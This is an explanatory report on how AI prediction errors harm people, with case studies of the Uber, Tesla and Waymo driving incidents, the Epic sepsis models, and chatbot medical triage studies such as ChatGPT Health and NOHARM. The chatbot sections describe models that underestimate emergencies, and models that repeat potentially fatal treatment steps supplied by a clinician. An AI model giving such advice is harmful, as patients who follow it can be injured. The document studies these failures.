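The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. It was designed to then hold back the brakes for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. Uber called this delay action suppression, and had added it because it was worried about false alarms that would make the car brake or swerve violently for a hazard that did not exist. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began.

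The delay applied whenever avoiding a collision would require braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared, or 0.71 g. The Tempe police calculated that the car could have averaged 0.92 g on that road. The software also limited jerk, which is how quickly the deceleration changes. If braking within these limits could still prevent the collision when the delay ended, the software would brake as hard as they allowed. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe.

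The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system that warned of collisions and braked automatically, including for pedestrians, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was controlling the car. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated how its system would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movement. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's system could also handle pedestrians only at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the car was going slightly faster than that until about a second before impact. Even so, the simulation suggests that a simpler system that didn't rely on Uber's labels could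 have prevented the crash or made it much less severe.

Uber changed several of these features before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new software kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and no longer suppressed braking. Uber also left Volvo's system on. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The simulation also included other software changes, so it does not show which change mattered most. The NTSB's list of technical changes does not include a new estimate of the classifier's uncertainty.

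Uber also reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But it was now testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph, while the cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph. Without the delay, false alarms might still increase at higher speeds and on busier roads.

### The probable cause

The NTSB did not name the software's predictions as the probable cause of the Tempe crash. It named the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system, because her personal phone distracted her throughout the trip. (The agency looks for ways to improve safety and does not assign legal blame.)

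Records from content providers showed that the operator's account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down for the last time 6 seconds before impact, just before the radar detected the woman, and looked up again about 1 second before impact. The operator said she had been attending to the tablet that displayed the system's status, but its data showed no interaction at that time.

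According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much better than the car's video implied. In the video, the woman becomes visible only about 2 seconds before impact. In a police test, an officer driving slowly towards the scene could see a colleague in similar dark clothing from 637 feet away.

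The NTSB also found that several failings at Uber contributed to the crash. The company had not properly assessed the risks of its tests, had supervised its operators poorly and had done too little about automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. A few months before the crash, Uber had gone from two operators per car to one. It had no safety division, and managers seldom checked the videos of operators at work. The other contributing factors the NTSB listed were Arizona's weak oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

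Prediction errors are still part of the explanation. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's known limitations, including the software's failure to label the woman correctly and predict her path. The agency expected a system under development to make such errors. It mainly criticized Uber for relying on one person to catch them and doing little to make sure that person was watching.

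### Williston and Delray Beach

On 7 May 2016, a truck turned left across a highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S travelling at 74 mph drove under the side of its trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. He was using Autopilot, which keeps a car in its lane and at a set speed or distance from the vehicle ahead but requires the driver to pay attention at all times. Kendall and Gal used the crash in 2017 to argue for uncertainty estimates.

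Kendall and Gal attributed the crash to a vision system that mistook the white side of the trailer for bright sky. Tesla had similarly said that Autopilot failed to perceive the white trailer against a brightly lit sky. If these accounts are right, the crash is a clear example of a confident error on an unfamiliar input.

The data recovered from the car cannot confirm that its software mistook the trailer for sky. NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) found no record that the software had identified the truck or recognised the coming collision, and none of the images recovered from the car's camera showed the crash. The software may have given the trailer some other label, or not detected it as an object at all.

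The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, gave a different explanation. According to its *ODI Resume* (2017), the automatic emergency braking system could not brake for traffic crossing the car's path. Tesla had designed the system to prevent rear-end collisions, and its camera software identified vehicles using a large collection of images of their rears. The side of a trailer was not a "true" target in that collection. The system would also brake only if the camera and the radar agreed, and the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla.

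This limitation was normal at the time. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several large suppliers, and none said that its systems up to the 2016 model year were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. In the agency's track tests, neither a Tesla Model S nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle crossing ahead. Since both makes failed this test, the crashed Tesla's failure to brake can be explained without the white trailer and bright sky.

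NHTSA adds in a footnote that the Tesla system was also designed to avoid stationary objects in the car's path when cruise control was on, as it was in the Williston crash. The NTSB found that the software did not detect the truck as a stationary object either. A perception failure may therefore have contributed to the crash, but the published evidence does not show what kind of failure it was.

The input at Williston was still unfamiliar in one sense, because a vision system trained to recognise the rears of vehicles was shown the side of a trailer. But the crash is weak evidence that an uncertainty estimate would have prevented it. The camera software would have had to assign the trailer a high uncertainty, and networks are often confident about unfamiliar images. The car would also have needed a rule for acting on that uncertainty without the radar's agreement, which was required partly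 to prevent false braking.

A warning to the driver might have been more useful than automatic braking. NHTSA estimated that the truck should have been visible to him for at least seven seconds, but he had been paying little attention. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of his 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It also found that Autopilot's design contributed by letting him stop paying attention for long periods and use the system in ways that Tesla's manual warned against.

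A very similar crash happened almost three years later, on 1 March 2019, when a Tesla Model 3 drove under the side of a trailer crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. He had switched on Autopilot's steering 9.9 seconds earlier. The car was travelling at 69 mph and did not brake or warn him. Tesla told investigators that its collision warning and emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic, according to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

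Tesla also disclosed that the vision system in the Delray Beach crash "did not consistently detect and track the truck", and that what it did detect never matched the radar data. The Williston record contains no similar disclosure. The wording suggests that the camera software may have detected the truck some of the time. If so, the software had some evidence of an obstacle, but not enough to meet the criteria for braking, and Delray Beach may be a better example than Williston of a car failing to use an uncertain signal. No published data show how strong that evidence was or how early it appeared.

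The NTSB again cited the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's overreliance on automation. This time it also criticised Tesla for not limiting Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for, and NHTSA for having no method to verify that manufacturers impose such limits. Tesla's manual restricted the steering function to limited-access highways, but the software would run on any road with adequate lane markings. The five-mile stretch of highway around the crash had 34 side roads and driveways. A system that checked its map before switching on could have ruled out this road without recognising the truck.

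### Waymo's recalls in 2026

The cars that crashed in Williston and Delray Beach had drivers who were supposed to watch the road, and the Uber car had a test operator. Waymo's taxis have no driver, so their software has to handle its own errors or call for remote help.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood, in San Antonio, Texas, swept the car away without injuring anyone.

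Waymo recalled 3,791 of its driving systems because, on faster roads, a car might slow down but not stop when it detected a flooded lane that it might not be able to cross. That is the number of systems that used the affected generations of Waymo's software, not the number of cars that had driven into water. The company estimated that all of these systems had the defect.

The space for the cause in Waymo's filing is blank. The filing shows that the car detected the water but doesn't explain why it kept going. The software may have underestimated the depth, estimated it correctly but applied a poor rule, or rated stopping on a fast road as more dangerous. The filing also doesn't show whether the software calculated a probability that the water was too deep. Attributing the failure to uncertainty estimation or to planning would therefore be a guess.

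The car's response resembled a common way to handle doubt, which is to slow down and continue with care. Slowing down helps with many uncertain hazards because it gives the car more time to collect information and reduces the damage if it hits something, but it works badly for deep water, which can carry away even a slow car.

On the day of the incident, Waymo began using weather information and map changes to keep its cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on faster roads. This first remedy did not rely on better recognition of water. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that Waymo was still developing the final remedy.

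A newer recall concerns construction zones on freeways. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix on six occasions. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped or restricted its freeway driving while it worked on the problem. In July it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 systems. The filing mentions no collisions or injuries.

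Waymo left the formal cause field blank in this filing too, but it described the defect more specifically. It said the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. Failing to recognise the cones as a closure is a perception error. If the car recognises the closure but drives in to avoid something else, the error is in how the planner ranks dangers, and labelling the scene more accurately would not fix it.

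The new software addresses both errors. It recognizes construction zones better and gives them higher priority. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in one, so the car can act before it is certain. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a third kind of error, in which Waymo cars stopped for school buses but set off again too early.

### Individual crashes and crash rates

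These cases don't show whether automated cars crash more or less often than human drivers. That comparison requires crashes per mile for both groups, on similar roads and in similar conditions, with the same definition of a crash. The NTSB identified the need for such figures as one of the safety issues in its Williston investigation.

Between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car, usually from behind. The Uber car hit something in only two, and in one of those the operator had taken over and steered into a parked car. In the remaining two, a pedestrian vandalised a stationary car. An analyst could count 37 events or 2, depending on the definition, and the NTSB gives no total mileage from which to calculate a rate. Little in the records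 indicated that the software could not predict the path of a jaywalking pedestrian.

A good average can hide failures in rare conditions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and an automated fleet has one. Suppose the fleet also meets a flooded fast road once every five million miles, and each time drives into the water and injures someone. These crashes add 0.2 per million miles, raising the fleet's rate to 1.2. The fleet is still much safer than human drivers overall, although most human drivers might have stopped at the water.

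Such failures can also cluster, because the cars in a fleet run the same software. Seven Waymo cars entered closed freeway lanes on one day. A storm over a large city could cause many cars to make the same error within an hour, after months in which that error had not shown up in the crash rate.

Restricting where and when the cars drive further complicates the comparison. After April 2026, Waymo kept its cars away from roads with a high risk of flooding, while human drivers could still use those roads. This makes the cars safer but also removes some of the most dangerous miles from their record. A fair comparison would have to exclude the same roads and weather from the human figures, so that the software's driving doesn't get credit for preventing crashes that the company avoided by not sending the cars out.

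## How prediction errors reach patients

In medicine, a person usually decides how to act on a prediction, so the harm from an error depends on that decision. If a program misses an infection, treatment may start late. If the program recommends the wrong drug, a doctor may prescribe it. If a chatbot tells someone with a dangerous illness to wait two days, that person may stay at home, where no doctor can notice the mistake.

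Harm of this kind is harder to see than a crash. One example is delayed treatment of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that associates each hour of delay with a 4% increase in mortality. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that 97 patients died in 1,345 stays with sepsis over four months at the University of Michigan's hospital. If a faulty program had delayed treatment by an hour in every one of those stays, and the delay raised each patient's risk of death by 4% of its previous value, about four more patients would have died. Chance can easily move a total of 97 by ten, so the hospital's death count would not reveal the fault. None of the four deaths would look unusual either,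 because some patients with sepsis die even after prompt treatment.

Missed cases are also harder for staff to report than false alarms. Nurses notice false alarms and complain about them, but a nurse who receives no alert may not know that the program should have sent one. To report the error, someone has to suspect that the disease alone did not cause the harm, check the program's output and work out what would have happened if it had sent an alert.

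### The same disease at another hospital

Developers usually test a model on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested models on X-rays from other hospitals. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives each network's AUC, the accuracy measure used earlier for the retinal networks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

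| Training images | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | – | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | – | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Both networks trained at a single hospital did significantly worse at the other hospital. Neither did significantly worse in Indiana, but only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia, so the test could easily have missed a real drop.

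The jointly trained network scored 0.931 on the combined images (last row), but at each hospital separately it was about as accurate as the network trained there alone. The combined score was so high because pneumonia was far more common at Mount Sinai (34.2% of images) than at NIH (1.2%), which makes the hospital a strong clue to the diagnosis. The score is therefore not evidence that training on two hospitals solves the problem.

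Of the pneumonia images from the two hospitals, 91.5% came from Mount Sinai, while 79.9% of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. A program that used only the hospital, ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH image, would have an AUC of about 0.857, halfway between those figures. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a program on their test images. They also trained a network to recognise the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two hospitals.

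To test whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible, Zech and colleagues built new training sets with controlled rates. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new images from the training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the rate of the other, the score rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. A hospital that bought such a network because of its published score would get less accuracy than it expected.

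This was a simulated screening task, and no doctor used the predictions. The result shows that a model can score well on a test by relying on a cue that is useless elsewhere, but it doesn't show how often commercial products have that fault.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model on their patients. Epic Systems, a large supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model was a form of logistic regression, much simpler than a neural network. Every 15 minutes, it combined a patient's data in a weighted sum and turned the result into a sepsis risk score.

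In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) compared the Epic Sepsis Model's scores with the records of 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, lower than the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported.

Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At an alert threshold of 6, the model detected 843 of these cases and missed 1,709 (67%). It also produced alerts in 6,128 stays without sepsis, for a total of 6,971. Only 183 of the 843 detected cases were in patients who had not received timely antibiotics. If those 183 are the cases in which an alert could have improved treatment, staff would have had to assess about 38 patients to find each one.

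The 1,709 missed cases did not necessarily lead to injuries, because doctors may have recognised the sepsis without an alert, as they did before the hospital had the model. Wong, Otles and colleagues measured how well the scores matched the diagnoses, but did not examine whether the lack of an alert delayed anyone's treatment.

Part of the explanation is how Epic defined sepsis for training. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers took their cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis, which is when an alert is least useful. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the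 patient* reports that the model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. That figure fell to 63% when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% when they used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan study. Karandeep Singh, one of the study's authors, said that the two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, and that a definition based on billing codes is not the one that matters to patients. He did not call Epic's own analysis wrong.

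A model that relies on doctors' orders is also vulnerable to changes in clinical practice. If a hospital starts giving antibiotics earlier, or to more people as a precaution, the inputs change even though the patients' illnesses do not. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs for the same model at different hospitals that range from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

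### A new disease

In early 2020 the sepsis model began receiving data from patients with COVID-19, a disease nobody had seen when Epic developed the model. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts before and after the first COVID-19 cases. Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals together had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts per day. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

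Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients with alerts, but not the number of alerts. Many of the extra alerts probably came from COVID-19 patients, and some were probably justified, since more than a quarter of people in hospital during the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts were accurate. They point out that even an accurate alert could lead to the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections.

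The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020, after nurses reported getting too many. The nurses could notice the problem because the new disease increased the number of alerts. They might have had no reason to complain if the number had fallen.

### New equipment and different patients

A new scanner or camera can change the input even when the patient hasn't changed, as the fifth type of camera did in the retinal study. That study used stored images, so it shows how an equipment purchase could affect patients but doesn't show that one did.

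A test of the second version of Epic's sepsis model provides evidence about different groups of patients. This version, released in 2022, replaced the weighted sum with a large collection of small decision trees and lets hospitals adjust the model to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, each of which had adjusted it before use.

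| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Alert threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of patients with an alert who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The old version's AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 across the sites, and the new version beat it at every one. The new version was less accurate at Michigan and Oregon, which take many complicated cases, than at the two systems that include community or safety-net hospitals. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is harder to predict when it develops during a hospital stay than when the patient arrives with it. They found no major differences in performance by age, sex or race beyond those explained by how common sepsis was in each group.

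Using one hospital's threshold at another could cause errors. With these thresholds, a score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and no individual score would have revealed the problem.

Epic acknowledges that the new version's scores are unreliable in the first hour after arrival for patients who have no blood count yet, and it recommends discarding those scores. Between 10% and 30% of the sepsis cases at the four sites were in this group. The number of patients affected depends on how fast a hospital takes and processes blood, so this is another way local practice limits what a model can do.

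In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the old one, which did badly in Michigan. The new version is better, but Wong, Currey and colleagues did not study whether it saves lives. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* cites a study at several hospitals that linked a different system, TREWS from Johns Hopkins University, to fewer deaths from sepsis. TREWS differs from Epic's model in so many ways that no single feature explains the contrast.

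### One fluent answer from a chatbot

A large language model, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, writes its answer one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. Unlike a deterministic model, a chatbot can therefore give different answers to the same question, even though the model's weights are fixed.

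To the user, a chatbot works much like a deterministic model. The user sees a single fluent answer and can't tell whether ten more attempts would produce the same advice. Displaying the token probabilities would not help much, because they apply to wording. For example, probability is split between "Go to the emergency department" and "call an ambulance", although both treat the situation as urgent.

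Asking the chatbot how sure it is may not help either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to judge how urgently people with psychiatric problems needed care and to rate their own confidence. Of 1,665 confidence ratings, 95.6% were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that the chatbots had classed as less urgent.

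Asking a model the same question several times can be more informative. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports a test that gave 21 models a clinician's reasoning containing harmful next steps. Many models repeated some of these steps. GPT-5 at its high setting repeated 59.3% of the mildly harmful steps and 25.9% of the potentially fatal ones. The researchers then kept only the steps that appeared in most of a model's answers to the same case. For 10 of the 21 models, this filter would remove every potentially fatal step. It also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones.

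Unlike a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels, a chatbot that gives open-ended answers can name a rare disease that no developer listed. But its answer can also be wrong by omission, because it may leave out a test the patient needs even if every sentence is true.

### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it missed

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it that month in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Doctors wrote 60 descriptions of patients, covering 30 medical situations with and without test results. The researchers submitted each description in 16 variants, which differed in details such as the patient's race and gender, and collected 960 responses. Each time, the chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A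 (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

The result that drew most attention was that ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent letter in 52% of the true emergencies. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, and all 64 concern just two medical situations:

| Situation | Information given | Responses that were not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | With test results | 13 of 16 |
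| Severe asthma attack | Symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With test results | 5 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms only | 0 of 16 |

(Diabetic ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of people with diabetes.) The researchers separately tested four emergencies with unmistakable signs: a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health chose D in all 128 responses. These responses are not part of the 960, and including them would lower the share of missed emergencies from 52% to 17% (33 of 192). The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot misses emergencies in general. It is much better evidence that the chatbot handled the asthma attack badly, underestimating it in 28 of 32 responses.

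In both missed situations, the patient does not yet look desperately ill, and the danger is that the illness will get worse. The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief, and the test results pointed to approaching respiratory failure. The chatbot noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In one of the ketoacidosis responses, it described the pattern as "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but still chose the same option. It named the disease correctly but misjudged the urgency, so checking whether the diagnosis was familiar would not have caught the mistake.

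It is unclear whether these patients were unfamiliar inputs. In the published peer reviews of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, one reviewer suggested that the errors probably reflect the distribution of the training data. That is plausible, since the emergencies ChatGPT Health recognised were the textbook ones, but checking it would require access to the training data, which the study did not have.

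Chance may also have affected the responses. The 16 ketoacidosis descriptions with test results contained the same medical facts, yet 5 led to the wrong letter and 11 to the right one. The researchers ran each variant only once, so they could not tell whether any single response was due to a changed detail or to random sampling. They found no significant effect of race or gender on missed urgency, but with so few errors they could not rule one out. In borderline cases, adding a comment from another person to the message raised the share of shifted recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

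One scenario described a person with suicidal thoughts who had identified a method. ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis message in all 16 conversations that described only the symptoms, but in none of the 16 that also included laboratory values and vital signs, even though those values did not make the person any safer.

The chatbot also recommended more care than necessary in 65% of its responses about patients who could safely stay at home. Making it more cautious would reduce the missed emergencies but send even more people to the doctor unnecessarily.

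*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) criticizes the test's answer format. The instructions required a single letter and told the chatbot to choose one even if it would normally ask a question first. In ordinary use, it could have asked the asthma patient for more details. One of the ketoacidosis replies did advise seeking emergency care sooner if the patient kept vomiting, a condition that a single letter could not express. This objection makes the 52% a weaker forecast of what happens to real users, but it does not excuse the explanations, which reassured patients about the wrong things. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, considers real-world triage the decisive test for such tools and writes that human clinicians currently do better at it.

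### Severe errors across 31 language models

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test based on 100 real written consultations in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug, by how much harm taking or omitting the action could cause a patient. The researchers then compared the advice of 31 language models with these ratings.

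The worst model made at least one potentially severe error in 22.2% of the cases, and the best did so in about 9%. Omissions, such as not ordering a critical test, accounted for 76.6% of the severe errors across all models. That share partly reflects the design of the evaluation, because a program that picked actions at random would have made 64% of its severe errors by omission. Still, a doctor who only checks each recommendation for mistakes would miss most of the severe errors.

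Recommending nothing except reassurance would have led to a severe error in about 29% of the cases, a higher rate than any of the models had. Ten internal medicine physicians worked on 30 of the cases without AI. On a combined measure of safety, they scored 9.7 percentage points lower than the best model and 19.2 points higher than the weakest models. On this measure, the choice of model mattered more than whether the advice came from a model or a person. General test scores are only a rough guide to that choice, because only two of the benchmarks checked correlated with safety, and each explained about 40% of the differences in safety between models.

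The first version of the study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released newer ones. An expanded version gave similar results. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) reports that the expanded version found potential for severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, with omissions behind more than 80% of severe errors. The tasks and models both changed, so this does not show that models got worse. Wu and colleagues caution that their automatic grader often counted an action as missing when the answer implied it without stating it, so the true rates may be somewhat lower.

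### Fewer errors in Nairobi

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence of benefit from AI Consult, a tool used in real care at a network of clinics in Kenya. The tool runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. It sends the notes to a language model (GPT-4o at the time) at set points in the visit, such as after the clinician enters a diagnosis. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow mark comes with advice that the clinician can ignore. A red mark opens a warning that the clinician must read before continuing, but the clinician still makes every decision.

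The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics run by Penda Health, where about half of the clinicians had AI Consult. Independent physicians checked the visit records for errors. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

The effect on patients is less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that chance could explain. The reviewers judged care by the written notes, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write more could make care look better than it was. This is unlikely to explain all of the improvement, since the clinicians also prescribed fewer inappropriate drugs. All but one of the study's authors work for Penda Health or OpenAI, both of which have an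 interest in the result.

Penda's patient safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. An earlier audit of 100 responses from the tool's first version found none unsafe. Both findings are encouraging, but safety reports are more likely to reveal bad advice than a missed warning. If the tool showed a green mark for a patient with a serious illness and the clinician moved on, staff might never connect the outcome with the mark.

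The Nairobi results are compatible with those from the 31 models. In Nairobi the model reviewed a plan that a clinician had already made, so when it missed something, the patient was often no worse off than without it. In the test of the 31 models, each model's answer was the whole plan, and any omission counted as an error. Penda's clinicians have three years of academic training and a one-year internship, and they see a very wide range of diseases, so a second opinion may help them more than it would help a specialist.

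### Errors in tests and injuries to patients

Most of this evidence about dangerous predictions comes from simulated cases or stored records: X-rays that no doctor read with the model's help, ChatGPT Health's answers to invented patients, and repeated runs of 31 models on 100 consultations. *No-Harm-Jury* cites another such test, in which four chatbots gave unsafe answers to 5% to 13% of 222 patient questions. The sepsis studies are closer to patient care because their scores came from real patients, but they only compared those scores with diagnoses. None of these studies traced an injury or death to a particular prediction.

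An error rate from a test is only one of the numbers that go into an estimate of harm. For a chatbot that advises the public, the calculation looks like this:

$$P(\text{injury}) = P(\text{emergency}) \times P(\text{wrong advice} \mid \text{emergency}) \times P(\text{person follows it}) \times P(\text{injury} \mid \text{delay})$$

Suppose 1 in 1,000 questions comes from someone with an emergency that is not yet obvious, and the chatbot underestimates 52% of these emergencies. If 20% of the people it misadvises stay home because of the answer, and the delay injures 10% of those who stay home, the result is about 10 injuries per million questions. Only the 52% comes from a study, and it is based on two medical situations. The other three numbers are invented, and changing all three by a factor of three in the same direction would make the result 27 times higher or lower.

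To get real numbers, someone would have to link predictions to outcomes. A hospital can do this for a model in its own records because it stores both the scores and the diagnoses. This is how Michigan found out how many sepsis cases the first Epic model missed. Wong, Currey and colleagues note that health systems commonly install such tools without checking them on their own patients. The link is harder to make for a consumer chatbot because the company has the conversation and the hospital has the outcome. A doctor who treats a late case of ketoacidosis may never learn that the patient asked a chatbot for advice two days earlier, in which case the doctor will record only the ketoacidosis.

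## How the cost of an error changes what a model should output

Acting on a model's most probable label is best only if all mistakes are equally harmful, which is rarely true in driving and medicine. Braking for a plastic bag briefly delays a car's passengers, but mistaking a pedestrian for a bag may kill someone. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, combines the severity of each mistake with the model's probabilities.

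### The probability at which a car should brake

Suppose an object ahead is either a bag or a pedestrian, and the car can brake or drive on. The costs below are invented, and only their ratio matters.

| | Pedestrian | Bag |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 | 1 |
| Drive on | 1,000 | 0 |

The expected cost of an action is the average of its possible costs, weighted by their probabilities. If $p$ is the probability of a pedestrian, braking has an expected cost of $1-p$ and driving on has an expected cost of $1000p$. Braking is therefore cheaper when

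$$1000p > 1 - p, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > \frac{1}{1001} \approx 0.1\%$$

For other costs, the threshold is the cost of braking needlessly divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a collision. If the two costs are equal, the threshold is 50%, which means acting on the more likely label.

Suppose a classifier gives an object a 97% probability of being a bag and a 3% probability of being a pedestrian. The top label is "bag", and a program that receives only this label drives on. Driving on has an expected cost of 30, and braking has an expected cost of 0.97. If the probability of a bag were 99.99%, the label would be the same, but the expected cost would be 0.1 for driving on and almost 1 for braking. The program should brake in the first case and drive on in the second, but it can't distinguish the two from the label alone.

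Similarly, a doctor examining a photograph of a rash may do better to follow up as if it were melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma loses valuable time (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*).

A developer could build the costs into the model and have it output "brake" directly, but this works only while the costs stay the same. If a truck is following closely, a needless emergency stop might cost 50 instead of 1. The threshold for braking then rises to 4.8%, and for the object with a 3% probability, driving on has a lower expected cost (30) than braking (48.5). A planner that receives the probability can redo this calculation for each situation.

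The probability has to be calibrated, though. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025) explain in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* that when forecasts are calibrated, no other way of turning them into actions gives a better average outcome than acting as if they were correct. This guarantee no longer holds if a change in the data makes the calibration worse.

### When the probability has little basis

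Suppose a self-driving car assigns a cost of 1,000 to hitting a pedestrian and a cost of 1 to braking unnecessarily. It meets an object unlike anything in its training data, and its classifier puts the probability that the object is a pedestrian at 0.01%. Driving on has an expected cost of 0.1 and braking has an expected cost of almost 1, so the car drives on. Raising the cost of a collision would make the car brake at lower probabilities, but it could still fail to brake for a pedestrian if the classifier's probability is far too low.

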